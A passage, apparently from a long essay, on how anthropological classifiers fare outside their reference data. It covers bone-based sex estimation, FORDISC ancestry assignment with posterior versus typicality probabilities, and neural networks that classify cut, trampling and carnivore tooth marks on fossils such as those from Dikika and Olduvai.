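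The French formula's cut-off is 33.9 mm, and the Portuguese men averaged only 32.9 mm. The cut-off looks high even for the French sample, where women averaged 30.8 mm and men 35.1 mm, so the printed formula may contain an error. But a cut-off of 33.0 mm, halfway between the French averages, would still have misclassified about half the Portuguese men.

A formula from the American Hamann-Todd collection did much better, correctly classifying 80% of women and 84% of men. Its cut-off is 30.6 mm, the same one Luna would choose for the Portuguese. Cultural or geographic distance was a poor guide to which formula would work here, since the American one worked and the French one failed.

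A real case from Egypt closely resembles the invented cemetery with smaller thigh bones. *How reliable is the application of the sex classifier* (2023) tested a classifier of skull surfaces that had been more than 90% accurate on Czech and French skulls. On 96 modern Egyptians, its accuracy was 90% and its AUROC 0.99. On 54 Old Kingdom skulls, more than 4,000 years old, its accuracy fell to 61%, but its AUROC was still 0.92. As the paper concludes, the classifications of the ancient skulls are unreliable, though here too a new cut-off might make them reliable.

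More elaborate methods can also fail when the change in build is larger. Godinho, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling geometric morphometrics and machine learning for mandibular sex estimation*, trained 11 kinds of model on the lower jaws of modern Portuguese people. Models that used both the size and the shape of the jaw averaged 90% accuracy on other jaws from the same collection, but 63% on 18 jaws from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan from the end of the last ice age. The Sudanese women's jaws were as large as the Portuguese men's, and one model classified 17 of the 18 jaws as male. Models that used shape alone did no better, averaging 60%. The sex labels for the Sudanese jaws came from the rest of the skeleton, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

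### The disagreement in Porto

Even the pelvis seemed to fail as a guide to sex in a nineteenth-century burial ground in Porto. *When Bones Blur the Lines* (Alves-Cardoso, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20% discordance between bones and DNA there. Of the 37 skeletons examined, only 14 received a sex from both methods, and the two results differed for six of them (43%). The 20% comes from dividing those six by the 30 people with a result from at least one method, although 16 of the 30 had only one result and so could not be compared. Under the English rule, which counts undecided skeletons as errors, the bones gave the correct sex for 8 of the 26 people with a DNA result (31%).

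Alves-Cardoso and colleagues suggest that men and women in this group differed less than usual, possibly because of poor nutrition, illness or other hardships. The sex estimated from the bones disagreed with the DNA for five of the ten men, whose skeletons had female features, and for one of the four women. Most of the group were men, so most errors would probably have involved men in any case, and these numbers are far too small to show that men were harder to classify.

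The pattern within the skeletons also fits poorly with the explanation that the sexes were simply more alike. If they had been, the skull should have become less accurate before the pelvis did, as happened in England. In Porto the pelvis indicated the wrong sex in all six cases, while the skull indicated the right one in two of them. In Portuguese collections of known sex from overlapping periods, the pelvis gives the correct sex for at least 90% of men.

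Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If sexing from the bones were 90% accurate, six or more errors in 14 would occur less than once in 500 samples of that size. But the sample is so small that the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

Poor preservation seems the most likely main cause of the disagreement between bones and DNA. Acidic, waterlogged soil had damaged the skeletons, and more than half could not be sexed from the bones. The same conditions damage DNA, so the DNA labels are less secure than in England. Of the 26 people with a DNA result, 22 were male. The burial ground may have held mostly men, but decay could also have produced part of this surplus, because a Y fragment is evidence of a man, while the team rightly did not accept a missing Y as proof of a woman. Four skeletons with female features have no DNA result. If all four were women, the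 rate of disagreement would drop from 43% to 33%.

Archaeologists have excavated more than 1,000 burials at the site, and the better-preserved skeletons could show what caused the errors. If men with intact pubic bones still look female, the sexes in Porto really were more alike. If the errors disappear wherever two or more Phenice traits survive, as they did in Cambridge, damage to the bones caused them.

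## Assigning skulls to populations that may not be on the list

When an anthropologist assigns a skull to a population, the right answer may not be among the options, because no list of populations includes everyone who has ever lived. Sexing a skeleton rarely has this problem, since nearly every skeleton is male or female. The problem is clearest with FORDISC, a computer program that forensic anthropologists use to estimate the ancestry of unidentified dead people.

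FORDISC compares a skull with reference groups from two collections. The Forensic Data Bank covers mostly modern Americans, in groups such as "white", "black" and "Hispanic". The other contains the anthropologist W. W. Howells's measurements of 2,504 skulls from 28 populations, including Zulus, medieval Norwegians and Easter Islanders. The user chooses which groups to include, and the program picks only from those, assigning the skull to the one it most resembles.

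### How the program measures resemblance

FORDISC uses discriminant functions, weighted sums of measurements like the one for Croatian thigh bones. With many groups it calculates several such sums, with weights that move the group averages as far apart as possible relative to the variation within groups. It then finds the group whose average is nearest to the skull. The measure of nearness is the Mahalanobis distance, D:

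D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of the skull's measurements and m is the list of the group's averages. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies within groups and how the measurements vary together. FORDISC pools S across all the groups. With only two measurements, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the skull's differences from the average in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two measurements.

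Suppose the skulls in a group average 180 mm long and 140 mm broad, with standard deviations of 6 mm and 5 mm and a correlation of 0.6. A skull of 186 by 145 mm is one standard deviation above average on both, so its D² is (1 − 1.2 + 1) / 0.64, or 1.25. A skull of 186 by 135 mm differs from the average by as many millimetres, but its D² is (1 + 1.2 + 1) / 0.64, or 5. Long skulls in this group tend to be broad, so a long, narrow one is more unusual.

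### Posterior and typicality

FORDISC turns these distances into two probabilities. If all the listed groups are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of a group is

exp(−D²/2) for that group ÷ the sum of exp(−D²/2) over all the listed groups

The posterior probabilities add up to 1. *Classification and Evaluation of Unusual Individuals Using FORDISC* (Freid and Jantz, 2005) explains that they are calculated on the assumption that the skull belongs to one of the groups.

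The typicality probability doesn't make that assumption. It is the share of a group's members that would be at least as far from the group's average as this skull. For two measurements that follow bell curves, it equals exp(−D²/2), which is 0.54 for the long, broad skull and 0.08 for the long, narrow one. Users often treat a typicality below 0.05 as a sign that the skull doesn't belong to the group.

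The invented skulls below show how differently the two probabilities can behave. The program compares each skull with two groups, X and Y, using two measurements.

| | D² from X | D² from Y | Posterior for X | Typicality in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near both groups | 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Near X only | 1 | 11 | 0.993 | 0.61 |
| Far from both | 30 | 40 | 0.993 | 0.0000003 |

The posterior depends only on the difference between the two values of D², which is 10 in both of the last two rows. Moving a skull away from every group can increase that difference. Suppose the averages of X and Y are two standard deviations apart on a single measurement. A skull at the average of X has a posterior of 0.88 for X. A skull five standard deviations beyond that average, on the side away from Y, has a posterior of 0.99999, although almost nobody in either group has a skull like it.

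Such results occur in casework. In *Identification of a decedent in a 103-year-old homicide case*, FORDISC compared a man's bones from below the skull with four groups, black and white American men and women. The posterior for white men was 0.919, but the typicality was at most 0.01. The investigators still reported the nearest group, which agreed with an earlier opinion based on the man's reddish-brown hair.

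### Nubians classified as Hungarians

Frank Williams, Robert Belcher and George Armelagos published a test of FORDISC in 2005. They used 42 skulls, about 1,650 to 2,350 years old, from Nubia, in what is now northern Sudan. The reference collections contain no Nubians, but Howells's includes Egyptians from about the same time, so the team expected the program to classify the skulls as Egyptian or, failing that, as another African group.

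The team set aside ten skulls with a typicality below 0.05. Of the other 32, FORDISC assigned eight to the Egyptians, six to medieval Hungarians, four to Easter Islanders, three to medieval Norwegians and three to Aboriginal Australians. It assigned the remaining eight to eight different groups, including groups from Kenya and Taiwan.

Williams and colleagues then compared the skulls with the modern Americans and other groups in the Forensic Data Bank. This time 14 were atypical, and the program classified 12 of the rest as white, 11 as black, three as Japanese, one as Hispanic and one as Native American. When the team deliberately entered the wrong sex, the number classified as Hispanic rose from one to seven. Part of the reason may be that the program's Hispanic sample contained only men, so it could classify a woman's skull as Hispanic only if the skull was entered as male.

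The team concluded that FORDISC was fundamentally flawed because human variation is gradual and occurs mostly within populations. They thought no method could reliably sort skulls by geography except at the extremes.

### The makers' reply

Ousley and Jantz, who wrote the program, have defended it with several colleagues. Their most convincing objection concerns the data. In *Understanding Race and Human Variation*, Ousley, Jantz and Freid (2009) point out that two of the 12 measurements Williams and colleagues listed, palate length and minimum forehead breadth, are not in Howells's collection. Either the test used only ten measurements, or someone entered these two in place of others. Ousley and colleagues also report that Williams's team refused repeated requests for the data. The published results are suspicious too, because two pairs of supposedly different skulls have the same posterior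 and typicality to three decimal places, and in one pair the skulls are recorded as different sexes.

Ousley and colleagues also argue that the standard of success was too strict. With the same ten measurements, FORDISC placed only 50% of Howells's own skulls in the right group, compared with 3.6% expected from guessing. Nobody should therefore have expected it to classify all the Nubians as Egyptian. It did much better on a larger Nubian sample from the fortress of Mirgissa. Using 17 measurements, it classified 142 of 237 skulls (60%) as nearest to the Egyptians and 183 (77%) as nearest to some African group. This refutes the claim that skulls contain almost no geographical information. But FORDISC also assigned nearly a quarter of these Nubians to another continent, which would matter a great deal to a detective trying to identify a single skull.

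Freid and Jantz's complaint that critics ignored typicality is weaker. They were responding to an early report of the Nubian test, and said that the two probabilities are usually enough to tell when a skull resembles none of the reference groups. The published test did calculate typicality, and its results support their warning about posteriors. All six skulls with a posterior above 0.6 were among the ten that the team set aside. One of the six, a woman's skull, had a posterior of 0.994 for Easter Island and a typicality that rounds to zero.

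But the typicality test did not flag the other 32 skulls, three-quarters of the sample. One man's typicality among medieval Hungarians was 0.996, which would make him closer to the Hungarian average than 99.6% of Hungarians were. His posterior was only 0.153, so a careful user would not have called him Hungarian. But requiring both a typicality above 0.05 and a posterior above 0.5 still lets through four skulls, one of which FORDISC assigned to Egypt and three to Australia. Raising the posterior threshold to 0.6 would have excluded these too, leaving no skulls classified. Measurement errors may explain some of these results, but FORDISC did not flag any errors.

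### Taking the right group off the list

Elliott and Collard (2009), in *Fordisc and the determination of ancestry from cranial measurements*, avoided some of these difficulties by using skulls from Howells's own collection. They tested 200 skulls from five populations, in Austria, Japan, California, Tasmania and South Africa, with up to 56 measurements each. They ran FORDISC on each skull twice, with and without the skull's own population on the list. They accepted a classification only if the typicality was above 0.01 and the posterior was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, FORDISC was correct for 80% of the skulls when their own population was on the list and for 24.5% when it was not.

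Because the skull's own population was not on the list, an assignment counted as correct if it was to a neighbouring population. According to *The Importance of Testing and Understanding Statistical Methods* (Siegel and Ousley, 2011), Elliott and Collard accepted only one neighbour per region. An Austrian skull had to be classified as Norwegian, and even Hungarian counted as wrong. The 24.5% therefore underestimates how often the program assigned skulls to a reasonable neighbouring population.

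Elliott and Collard's most quoted conclusion was that FORDISC could be expected to classify no more than 1% of skulls with confidence. Siegel and Ousley attribute this figure to a stricter rule, which counted a classification as wrong if its posterior was below 0.8, even if the nearest group was correct. Statisticians call a posterior of 0.8 strong, but don't treat a lower one as an error. Like raw accuracy in the English sexing studies, the rule doesn't separate uncertain classifications from wrong ones, so the other 99% of skulls were not all misclassified.

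Siegel and Ousley repeated the analysis without these cut-offs and found that 18% to 32% of classifications were correct, which is well above chance but still low. The range covers runs with all 56 measurements and runs with only ten from one part of the skull, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80%. When they removed a skull's own population from the list, they also counted any group from the right region as correct. By that standard, the program did about as well as it had at finding the exact population when it was listed. These two rates aren't directly comparable either, because a region is easier to identify than a population.

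### When the categories themselves are in doubt

The makers also say that FORDISC is meant for populations its reference groups represent. This is sound advice, and *Evaluation of ancestry from human skeletal remains*, a review of such methods, warns that the program cannot find a group whose region is missing from the reference data. But Williams and colleagues had noted that an investigator with an isolated skull may not know whether it comes from one of the reference populations. This is a version of the extrapolator's circle, because the investigator needs to know something about the person's origins before using the program to estimate them.

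More recent reviews describe the same limit outside the United States. *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology* (2025), written from South Africa, notes that FORDISC's reference data are largely North American, and reports accuracies of up to 73% for skull measurements among South African groups. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a rival program, AncesTrees, fell from 93% to between 48% and 70% on a highly mixed population. Adding another group to the list may not produce a right answer for someone whose ancestors came from several places.

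Anthropologists also disagree about what they are estimating. *What Are We Really Estimating?* (Spradley 2021) argues that they estimate population affinity, meaning resemblance to a particular population, and that textbooks are wrong to call it continental ancestry. *Ancestry Studies in Forensic Anthropology* (2021) points out that police and medical examiners often confuse ancestry with social race, and reports a worry that the estimate could hinder identification if investigators are racially biased. *Old Bones in New Databases* (2025) traces how one collection of skeletons entered FORDISC's database and argues that older racial thinking persists in the method.

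Skulls can differ between social categories even if those categories are not natural divisions of humanity. Ousley and colleagues used skulls to separate black and white Americans with 97% accuracy, and attributed the difference to ancestry from different continents and a long history of laws and customs against intermarriage. But they also separated northern from southern Japanese with 89% accuracy, and concluded that so many populations can be told apart this way that the idea of biological race is virtually meaningless.

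### Rejecting, widening or ruling out

A typicality cut-off lets a classifier reject skulls that are unusual for every listed population, but it can miss skulls from an unlisted population that resemble those of a listed one. If the two populations differ by one standard deviation on a single measurement, a cut-off of 0.05 would reject only 17% of the unlisted population, along with 5% of the listed one. More measurements can help if they reveal further differences, but a longer list of populations makes it more likely that a skull from an unlisted population will resemble one of them.

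*Diversity aboard a Tudor warship* (2021) used FORDISC to compare skulls from the wreck of the *Mary Rose*, a warship of Henry VIII, with modern black, Hispanic and white American men. One sailor's skull was closest to the Hispanic sample, with a posterior of 0.611 and a typicality of 0.823. It easily passed the typicality test, but he died in the sixteenth century, so his own population could not have been on the list.

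Adding groups makes it more likely that the right one is present, but also makes the choice harder. Ousley and colleagues' accuracy fell from 97% for two American groups to 84% when they added Japanese and Native Americans. It was at best 74% for 27 of Howells's groups. The list can also never be complete, even within one country. With ten measurements, Ousley and colleagues distinguished white American men born between 1840 and 1890 from those born between 1930 and 1980 with 96% accuracy. A reference group with the right name might therefore not represent a man born in 1860.

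Broader categories avoid some of this difficulty. When Ousley and colleagues compared three European and three African populations, they assigned 82% of skulls to the right population but 98% to the right continent. An unlisted European population might still be recognisable as European. But skulls from populations near a region's border can still be assigned to the wrong region. Even with the best 24 measurements, 9% of Howells's Egyptians were classified as Norwegian.

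Bulbeck, in *Principles underlying the determination of population affinity with craniometric data*, proposes using the measurements to eliminate populations. He finds that they generally can't establish a positive match, but that at least 13 of them together let an anthropologist rule out some populations with confidence. Elimination works even when the true population isn't on the list, because a skull can still be shown to be unlike Easter Islanders. For the Nubian skull that looked typically Hungarian, elimination might leave a long list of possible populations, which would be more accurate than "Hungarian" but of little help to a detective.

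## Cut marks, trampling and bite marks on fossil bone

DNA can reveal the sex of a medieval skeleton, but no laboratory test can determine what scratched a three-million-year-old bone. The target data will therefore never have labels, and researchers can check a classifier of fossil marks only indirectly.

Such scratches are often the only direct evidence of when human ancestors began to eat large animals. In 2010, McPherron and colleagues reported cut marks on two bones from Dikika in Ethiopia that are about 3.4 million years old. If stone tools made the marks, butchery is older than the 3.3-million-year-old tools from Lomekwi in Kenya, which are among the oldest reported. Other researchers think the marks came from trampling by hoofed animals or from crocodile bites. *A comparative bone surface modification database for revealing the origins and evolution of human carnivory* (2026) describes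 similar disputes about the Americas, including one over whether a mastodon's bones show that people were in California 130,000 years ago.

### Making marks by experiment

To build a reference set, researchers butcher carcasses with stone flakes, feed bones to captive animals, and tread on bones lying in sand or gravel. A stone edge typically leaves a V-shaped groove with very fine scratches inside it, while a tooth leaves a rounder groove or a pit. But a grain of sand scraped along a bone by someone's foot can leave a groove very similar to a cut.

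*Artificial intelligence provides greater accuracy in the classification of modern and ancient bone surface modifications* (Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues, 2020) trained and tested seven neural networks on microscope photographs of 488 cuts, 106 tooth marks and 63 trampling marks. The researchers made the cuts on cow bones with 22 flint flakes. The tooth marks came from lions and wolves, and the trampling marks from people in shoes treading on bones, mostly in sand. About 70% of the photographs were used for training and the rest for testing. The best network, already trained to recognise everyday objects in a million other pictures, was 92% accurate. In an earlier test, human specialists had scored 63% on the same kinds of marks.

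These photographs were the clearest of a larger collection. The team started with 418 tooth marks and more than 200 trampling marks, and discarded most of them because part of the image was distorted or out of focus, often where the bone curved. Fossil bones curve too, so the test may have been easier than the task the team built the network to do.

### What the 92% hides

Of the 211 marks in the test set, 152 were cuts. Someone who answered "cut" every time, without looking, would have been 72% accurate. The article also gives the network's success on each kind of mark, and only one set of counts fits those figures:

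| True cause | Classified as cut | Classified as tooth mark | Classified as trampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut (152) | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Tooth (36) | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Trampling (23) | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The network recognised every cut but only 7 of the 23 trampling marks (30%). Its balanced accuracy over the three kinds was 71%, where guessing would give 33%. (The counts add up to an overall accuracy of 90%, which is also the figure in the article's own table, although its text gives 92%.)

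The network classified seven trampling marks correctly, mistook nine for tooth marks and mistook seven for cuts. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues acknowledged this poor result but argued that it did little harm, because more of the errors were confusions with tooth marks than with cuts, and neither trampling nor a tooth mark is evidence of butchery. That argument does not cover the seven marks mistaken for cuts, which would be false evidence of butchery.

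These mistakes matter more at a fossil site, where cuts may be rare. In the test, the network classified 10 of the 59 other marks as cuts, or 17%. Suppose a site has 1,000 marks and 5% of them are cuts. At that rate, the network would classify about 160 of the 950 other marks as cuts. Even if it also found all 50 real cuts, only about a quarter of the 210 marks it classified as cuts would be real.

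This estimate assumes that the other marks at the site include tooth marks and trampling marks in the same proportions as the test. If they were all trampling marks, only about one "cut" in seven would be real. The 17% also comes from just 59 marks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%, and the share of "cuts" that are real could be anywhere from a sixth to a third. The base-rate formula could correct the count only if the network made errors at the same rate on fossils as on fresh bone.

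Researchers would rarely submit every scratch at a site to the network. They would pick the ones that look like cuts, which would raise the share of real cuts among them. But they would also be picking the trampling marks that most resemble cuts, and the network might do even worse on those than it did in the test.

The network missed no cuts in the test, so its results are more useful for ruling out butchery than for establishing it. When it classifies a mark as a cut, the odds that the mark is one increase about sixfold, which is not enough to make a cut likely if cuts are rare. A mark that it classifies as something else is very probably not a cut, provided that the mark and the photograph resemble those in the reference set.

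### One mark in two photographs

That condition did not hold at Dikika. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues applied the network to photographs that McPherron's team had published. It classified four marks on one bone as trampling and another as a tooth mark, broadly in line with what Domínguez-Rodrigo had argued in 2010. It classified mark A2, on the other bone, as a cut with high probability. But when the network was given a second photograph of A2 from the original publication, taken from a different angle and at a different magnification, it classified the mark as a tooth mark.

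Both pictures showed the same groove, so the shift was purely one of measurement. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues blamed the poor resolution of the second photograph and called such classifications unreliable. They gave more weight to the sharper picture, but described all their results on fossils as strictly preliminary because the fossil photographs were not taken in the same way as their reference photographs.

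They also cautioned that most of their trampling marks came from sand, whereas the sediments at Dikika include gravel, and their earlier experiments had shown that trampling on gravel can produce marks like those on the fossils. The classification of A2 as a cut therefore shows, at most, that the mark doesn't look like trampling on sand. The network also couldn't test whether crocodiles had made the marks, because all the tooth marks in its data came from lions and wolves.

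Unlike a human analyst, the network also had to choose one of three causes. Two of the three specialists who examined the bones for the original report called one mark unidentifiable, but the network classified it as a tooth mark.

In 2010, Domínguez-Rodrigo and two colleagues wrote that the marks on the bone with A2 would probably pass as genuine cuts in a less contentious setting. They doubted that the marks were cuts because the sediment was coarse, other marks on the bones looked like trampling, and the bones were older than any stone tool then known. The argument from age amounts to assuming a low base rate. That is legitimate, but the marks were supposed to help establish whether anyone was using stone tools at that time. Anyone who assumes this is very unlikely will need stronger evidence than the shape of a groove to change their mind.

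### Leopards and *Homo habilis*

The same research group has used image classifiers to identify the animals that bit two early humans. In *Early humans and the balance of power*, Vegara-Riquelme, Baquedano and Domínguez-Rodrigo (2025) examined tooth marks on two *Homo habilis* jaws from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania and attributed the marks to leopards. Rice University's *Rice anthropologist among first to use AI to uncover new clues* presented the finding as a challenge to the common view that this species was a dominant predator. Archaeology's *AI Analyzes Carnivore Tooth Marks on Human Ancestor Fossils* reported that the best classifier was more than 90% accurate in tests.

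Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning provides a robust framework to discern taxonomic carnivore agency*, then repeated the analysis with models designed to learn from few examples. The best model was 85% accurate at telling apart the bite marks of lions, leopards, hyenas and crocodiles, and it did about equally well on all four. Always answering "leopard" would have scored only 42%, so the 85% isn't explained by one category being common, though confounds could still account for some of it.

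The 2025 article lists three captive leopards as the source of its 544 leopard marks. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Pizarro-Monzo and colleagues (2024), in *Computer vision enables taxon-specific identification of African carnivore tooth marks on bone*, who first described those marks, mention a fourth, at a zoo in Dar es Salaam. The two articles together describe this reference set:

| Species | Marks | Animals | Food | Main cleaning method |
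|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 544 | 4 captive | Sheep, goat | Boiling, hydrogen peroxide |
| Hyena | 364 | 4 captive, plus a wild den | Deer; mostly sheep and goats at the den | Boiling, detergent |
| Lion | 264 | 14 captive | Cattle, horse | Boiling, detergent |
| Crocodile | 124 | 8 captive Nile crocodiles, plus dwarf crocodiles | Pig, boar, sheep, cattle | Boiling, hydrogen peroxide |

A network could learn to tell species apart by features of these photographs other than the tooth marks. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches bone, so a pale surface could point to a leopard or a crocodile rather than a lion or a hyena. Sheep and goat bones are smaller than cattle and horse bones. None of these features identifies a species by itself, but a network can combine several. The 2020 reference set had a similar weakness, because the cuts were on cow bones and many of the trampling marks were on deer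 bones.

In the 2025 study of the jaws, the group randomly varied the colour and brightness of the training images so that the models would rely less on them. In *Testing the reliability of geometric morphometric and computer vision methods*, Domínguez-Rodrigo, Vegara-Riquelme and colleagues (2025) also removed the bone around each mark from the photographs. On the original photographs of tooth pits alone, three networks were 81%, 77% and 73% accurate. With the surrounding bone completely removed and the colours varied, they were 76%, 79% and 74% accurate.

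This is good evidence that the networks don't depend on the surrounding bone. It doesn't rule out confounds inside the mark, where the bone comes from the same prey and was cleaned the same way. The group argues that prey species should make little difference, because the dense outer bone of different animals takes marks similarly. Butchery experiments support this, but they involved cuts. The cropping test also left out the Dar es Salaam leopard, because the team no longer had access to its bones.

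### The same animals in training and test

The test set was not independent of the training set. In 2024, Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues assigned the images to training and testing at random, without keeping each animal's marks together. The 2025 article describes a split of 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and doesn't mention grouping by animal either. Its test set contained 82 leopard marks. With only four leopards, a split without such grouping is practically certain to put marks from the same animal, and often from the same bone, in both the training and test sets.

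The 85% therefore measures how well a model recognises new bites from animals in its training data. The model could be relying partly on features such as one animal's worn or broken tooth, which wouldn't help it identify the bite of a leopard that lived nearly two million years ago. A stricter test would exclude one animal at a time from training and test the model on that animal's bites. The Dar es Salaam leopard would be a particularly good animal to exclude, because it ate different prey from the others and the team photographed its marks with different equipment.

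The equipment is another possible confound. The group photographed most of the reference marks with a Leica digital microscope, but used an Optika microscope with a three-megapixel camera for the *Homo habilis* jaws. They had also used an Optika for some of the lions and, again with a three-megapixel camera, for the Dar es Salaam leopard. A network might therefore associate the look of Optika pictures with leopards and lions. Nobody has shown that this happened. The team could test it by photographing hyena and crocodile marks with the Optika, or the jaws with the Leica.

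### Taking the wolf off the list

The two jaws are OH 7, a lower jaw with two tooth marks, and OH 65, an upper jaw with one. The 2025 article compares the new models, which had four animals as possible categories, with three older networks that also had a "wolf" category. Each cell below gives the most probable animal and its probability. An ensemble combines the results of several models.

| Model | OH 7, first mark | OH 7, second mark | OH 65 |
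|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, with wolf | Leopard, 0.97 | Leopard, 0.95 | Wolf, 0.75 |
| DenseNet201, with wolf | Leopard, 1.00 | Leopard, 0.99 | Leopard, 0.95 |
| VGG19, with wolf | Leopard, 1.00 | Hyena, 0.53 | Leopard, 0.46 |
| Few-shot ensemble, no wolf | Leopard, 1.00 | Leopard, 0.88 | Leopard, 0.44 |
| Meta-learning ensemble, no wolf | Leopard, 0.99 | Leopard, 0.93 | Leopard, 0.53 |

The results for OH 7 are fairly consistent. For OH 65, ResNet50, the most accurate of the three networks on the reference marks in 2024, favoured wolf, an animal that never lived in that part of Africa. It gave leopard a probability of only 0.13. Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues sensibly left wolves out of the new models for this reason, but removing an impossible answer doesn't make the remaining ones fit the mark any better. If we delete "wolf" from ResNet50's results and rescale the other four probabilities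 to add up to 1, leopard rises to 0.52, almost the same as in the new meta-learning ensemble.

A mark that strongly resembles a wolf's bite could have been made by another member of the dog family. African wild dogs are an obvious candidate, but the group could not include them because it had no bones they had gnawed. Sabre-toothed cats are also missing from the list. The models' probabilities work like FORDISC's posteriors, with no equivalent of typicality to show that a mark is unlike everything on the list. The group recognises this problem in its study of the methods' reliability, and suggests making marks with casts of extinct animals' teeth so that those animals can be added.

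The few-shot ensemble also gave OH 65 nearly equal probabilities for leopard (0.44) and crocodile (0.43). Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues had warned in their 2024 article that, with three animals to choose from, a model could choose one with a probability of only 34%. The 2025 article treats an identification as reliable only if both ensembles give it more than 70%, and it urges caution about the OH 65 result. Yet its abstract names both specimens and says the models confirm that leopards were preying on these hominins (members of the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives).

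Identifying the biter with certainty would not show that it killed the victim. Domínguez-Rodrigo, quoted in Archaeology, argues that leopards eat flesh and would have had little interest in remains that another carnivore had already stripped. This argument about leopards' behaviour is plausible and doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy.

### When several models agree

The group concludes from the agreement between the old and new models that the old ones had not merely memorised their data. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on one method of training. But all these models learned largely from the same marks, so a confound in the photographs could make them all attribute a mark to the same wrong animal.

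The group's reliability study tested seven tooth pits from another site at Olduvai, about 1.8 million years old. Four were well preserved, and the combined result for each was hyena, though only weakly for one. Plant roots and minerals had altered the other three, which ResNet50 classified as the work of a lion (probability 0.95), a leopard (0.89) and a crocodile (0.85). A high probability is therefore not enough reason to trust the classification of a damaged mark.

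For two of the altered pits, at least one of the other two networks disagreed with ResNet50, so a careful user would have doubted the identification. For the third, all three networks chose leopard, with a combined probability of 0.84, well above the group's threshold of 0.7. With only these three networks, the identification would have seemed correct. But a version of ResNet50 trained by meta-learning classified the same pit as a lion's, with a probability of 0.78. The group rightly concluded that none of the three identifications could be trusted.

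### The dispute over new data

Courtenay, Vanderesse and colleagues (2024) criticized this kind of work more broadly in *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Is Not Yet the Answer to Taphonomic Equifinality*. Equifinality means that different causes can leave the same mark. They re-examined three published sets of photographs, trained networks on them again and tested the networks more strictly. The networks did worse on new data than the earlier studies had suggested. They also judged all three sets far from ideal for any kind of analysis, and advised extreme caution until researchers have larger, better-balanced sets of good photographs showing marks more like those on fossils.

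Domínguez-Rodrigo and three colleagues replied in 2025, in *Reassessing Deep Learning (and Meta-Learning) Computer Vision as an efficient method*, that the critics had left too few images for training, with a training set only 20% larger than the test set. Some categories had fewer than ten images for tuning. Networks trained this way might do badly because they had learned too little, whatever the quality of the original studies. The reply also reported coding errors in how the critics had prepared the images.

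The group then retrained the original models and compared them with improved versions. For the improved versions, the group varied the images more, used different parts of the data in turn for tuning, and used meta-learning, which needs fewer examples and so left enough images for a separate final test. The results hardly changed. They also didn't change when the group tested the original models on photographs of newly made marks.

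The complaint about training size is reasonable, because networks of this kind need many examples, but the original work also suffered from small samples. In the 2025 article on leopards, the group says that its earlier tooth-mark study had too few images for a separate final test set. The test on newly made marks is the best answer to the charge that the networks had memorised their data. It doesn't answer the critics' worry about fossils, since the new experimental marks are as fresh as the old ones. The two sides disagree less about the photographs than they seem to, since the reply describes the original models as pilot studies limited by the quality and number of their images.

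A related argument concerns resampling, which enlarges a small data set by drawing the same cases repeatedly. If researchers resample before they separate training data from test data, copies of one mark can end up in both. According to *A comparative bone surface modification database for revealing the origins and evolution of human carnivory*, McPherron and colleagues showed in 2022 that this error probably explained why a 2018 study by Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano had separated cuts, trampling and tooth marks with 100% accuracy. Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano replied in *On bootstrapping, data overfitting and crocodiles* that the error made little difference, with accuracies of 88% to 98% when they resampled properly and 86% to 98% when they did not.

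Their critics, Courtenay and others, also reported 100% accuracy in some studies, using a different technique that places a small number of points on a three-dimensional model of each mark. Domínguez-Rodrigo's group suspects that they reached that score by choosing neat, oval pits. When the group tried to trace the outlines of its own 549 pits, only 284 had a clear edge, and classifiers that used the outlines were 25% to 35% accurate, where guessing would give 25%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a flat outline omits the pit's depth, which the three-dimensional technique partly records. But the tracing does show that irregular pits are common, and leaving them out of a reference set will make any method look more accurate than it is.

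### Crocodiles and cattle

The Olduvai deposit that yielded the OH 7 jaw also yielded a foot, OH 8. *A New Horned Crocodile from the Plio-Pleistocene Hominid Sites at Olduvai Gorge* (Brochu, Njau and colleagues, 2010) describes tooth marks on the foot that are characteristic of crocodiles. The sharp ridge on an unworn crocodile tooth leaves a line that divides the mark in two. Different animals may have bitten the jaw and the foot, so these marks don't contradict the identification of a leopard as the animal that bit the jaw. But they make it important that a classifier can recognise crocodile marks.

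Crocodiles were the weakest part of the reference set. The most accurate network of 2024 recognised only 45% of their marks, although the newer models do much better. The group believes that most of the marks from its main crocodile experiment came from the two oldest animals, which kept the others away from the food. All its crocodiles belonged to living species, but the horned crocodile that Brochu and colleagues described, which lived at Olduvai at about the same time as the owner of the foot, is extinct.

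The experiments for cuts and trampling differ just as much in how closely they resemble the past. The paper on the 2026 database criticises a study by Courtenay and others in which one right-handed person made every cut, at right angles to the bone. Such cuts vary little and are easy to classify. The database contains 411 cuts, of which 132 came from realistic butchery and 279 were deliberate incisions, 207 of them made by a machine. The paper compares the two groups and finds them similar enough to combine.

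To make trampling marks, the team put cleaned pieces of cow bone into corrals and let 25 to 30 heifers walk over them for half an hour. The heifers weighed 350 to 550 kg, while the people who trod on bones for the 2020 study weighed 52 to 80 kg. The team took 12 measurements from three-dimensional scans instead of photographs, including the width and opening angle of the groove.

Their two methods were 76% and 74% accurate on the four kinds of mark in the database, which also include blows from hammerstones. The more accurate one classified 40 of the 132 trampling marks (30%) as cuts, the same proportion as in the 2020 study (7 of 23). The two teams used different tramplers and recorded the marks differently, so the confusion probably comes less from either technique than from a real overlap between the marks that feet and stone tools leave on bone.

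## Genetic height scores across Europe and in ancient people

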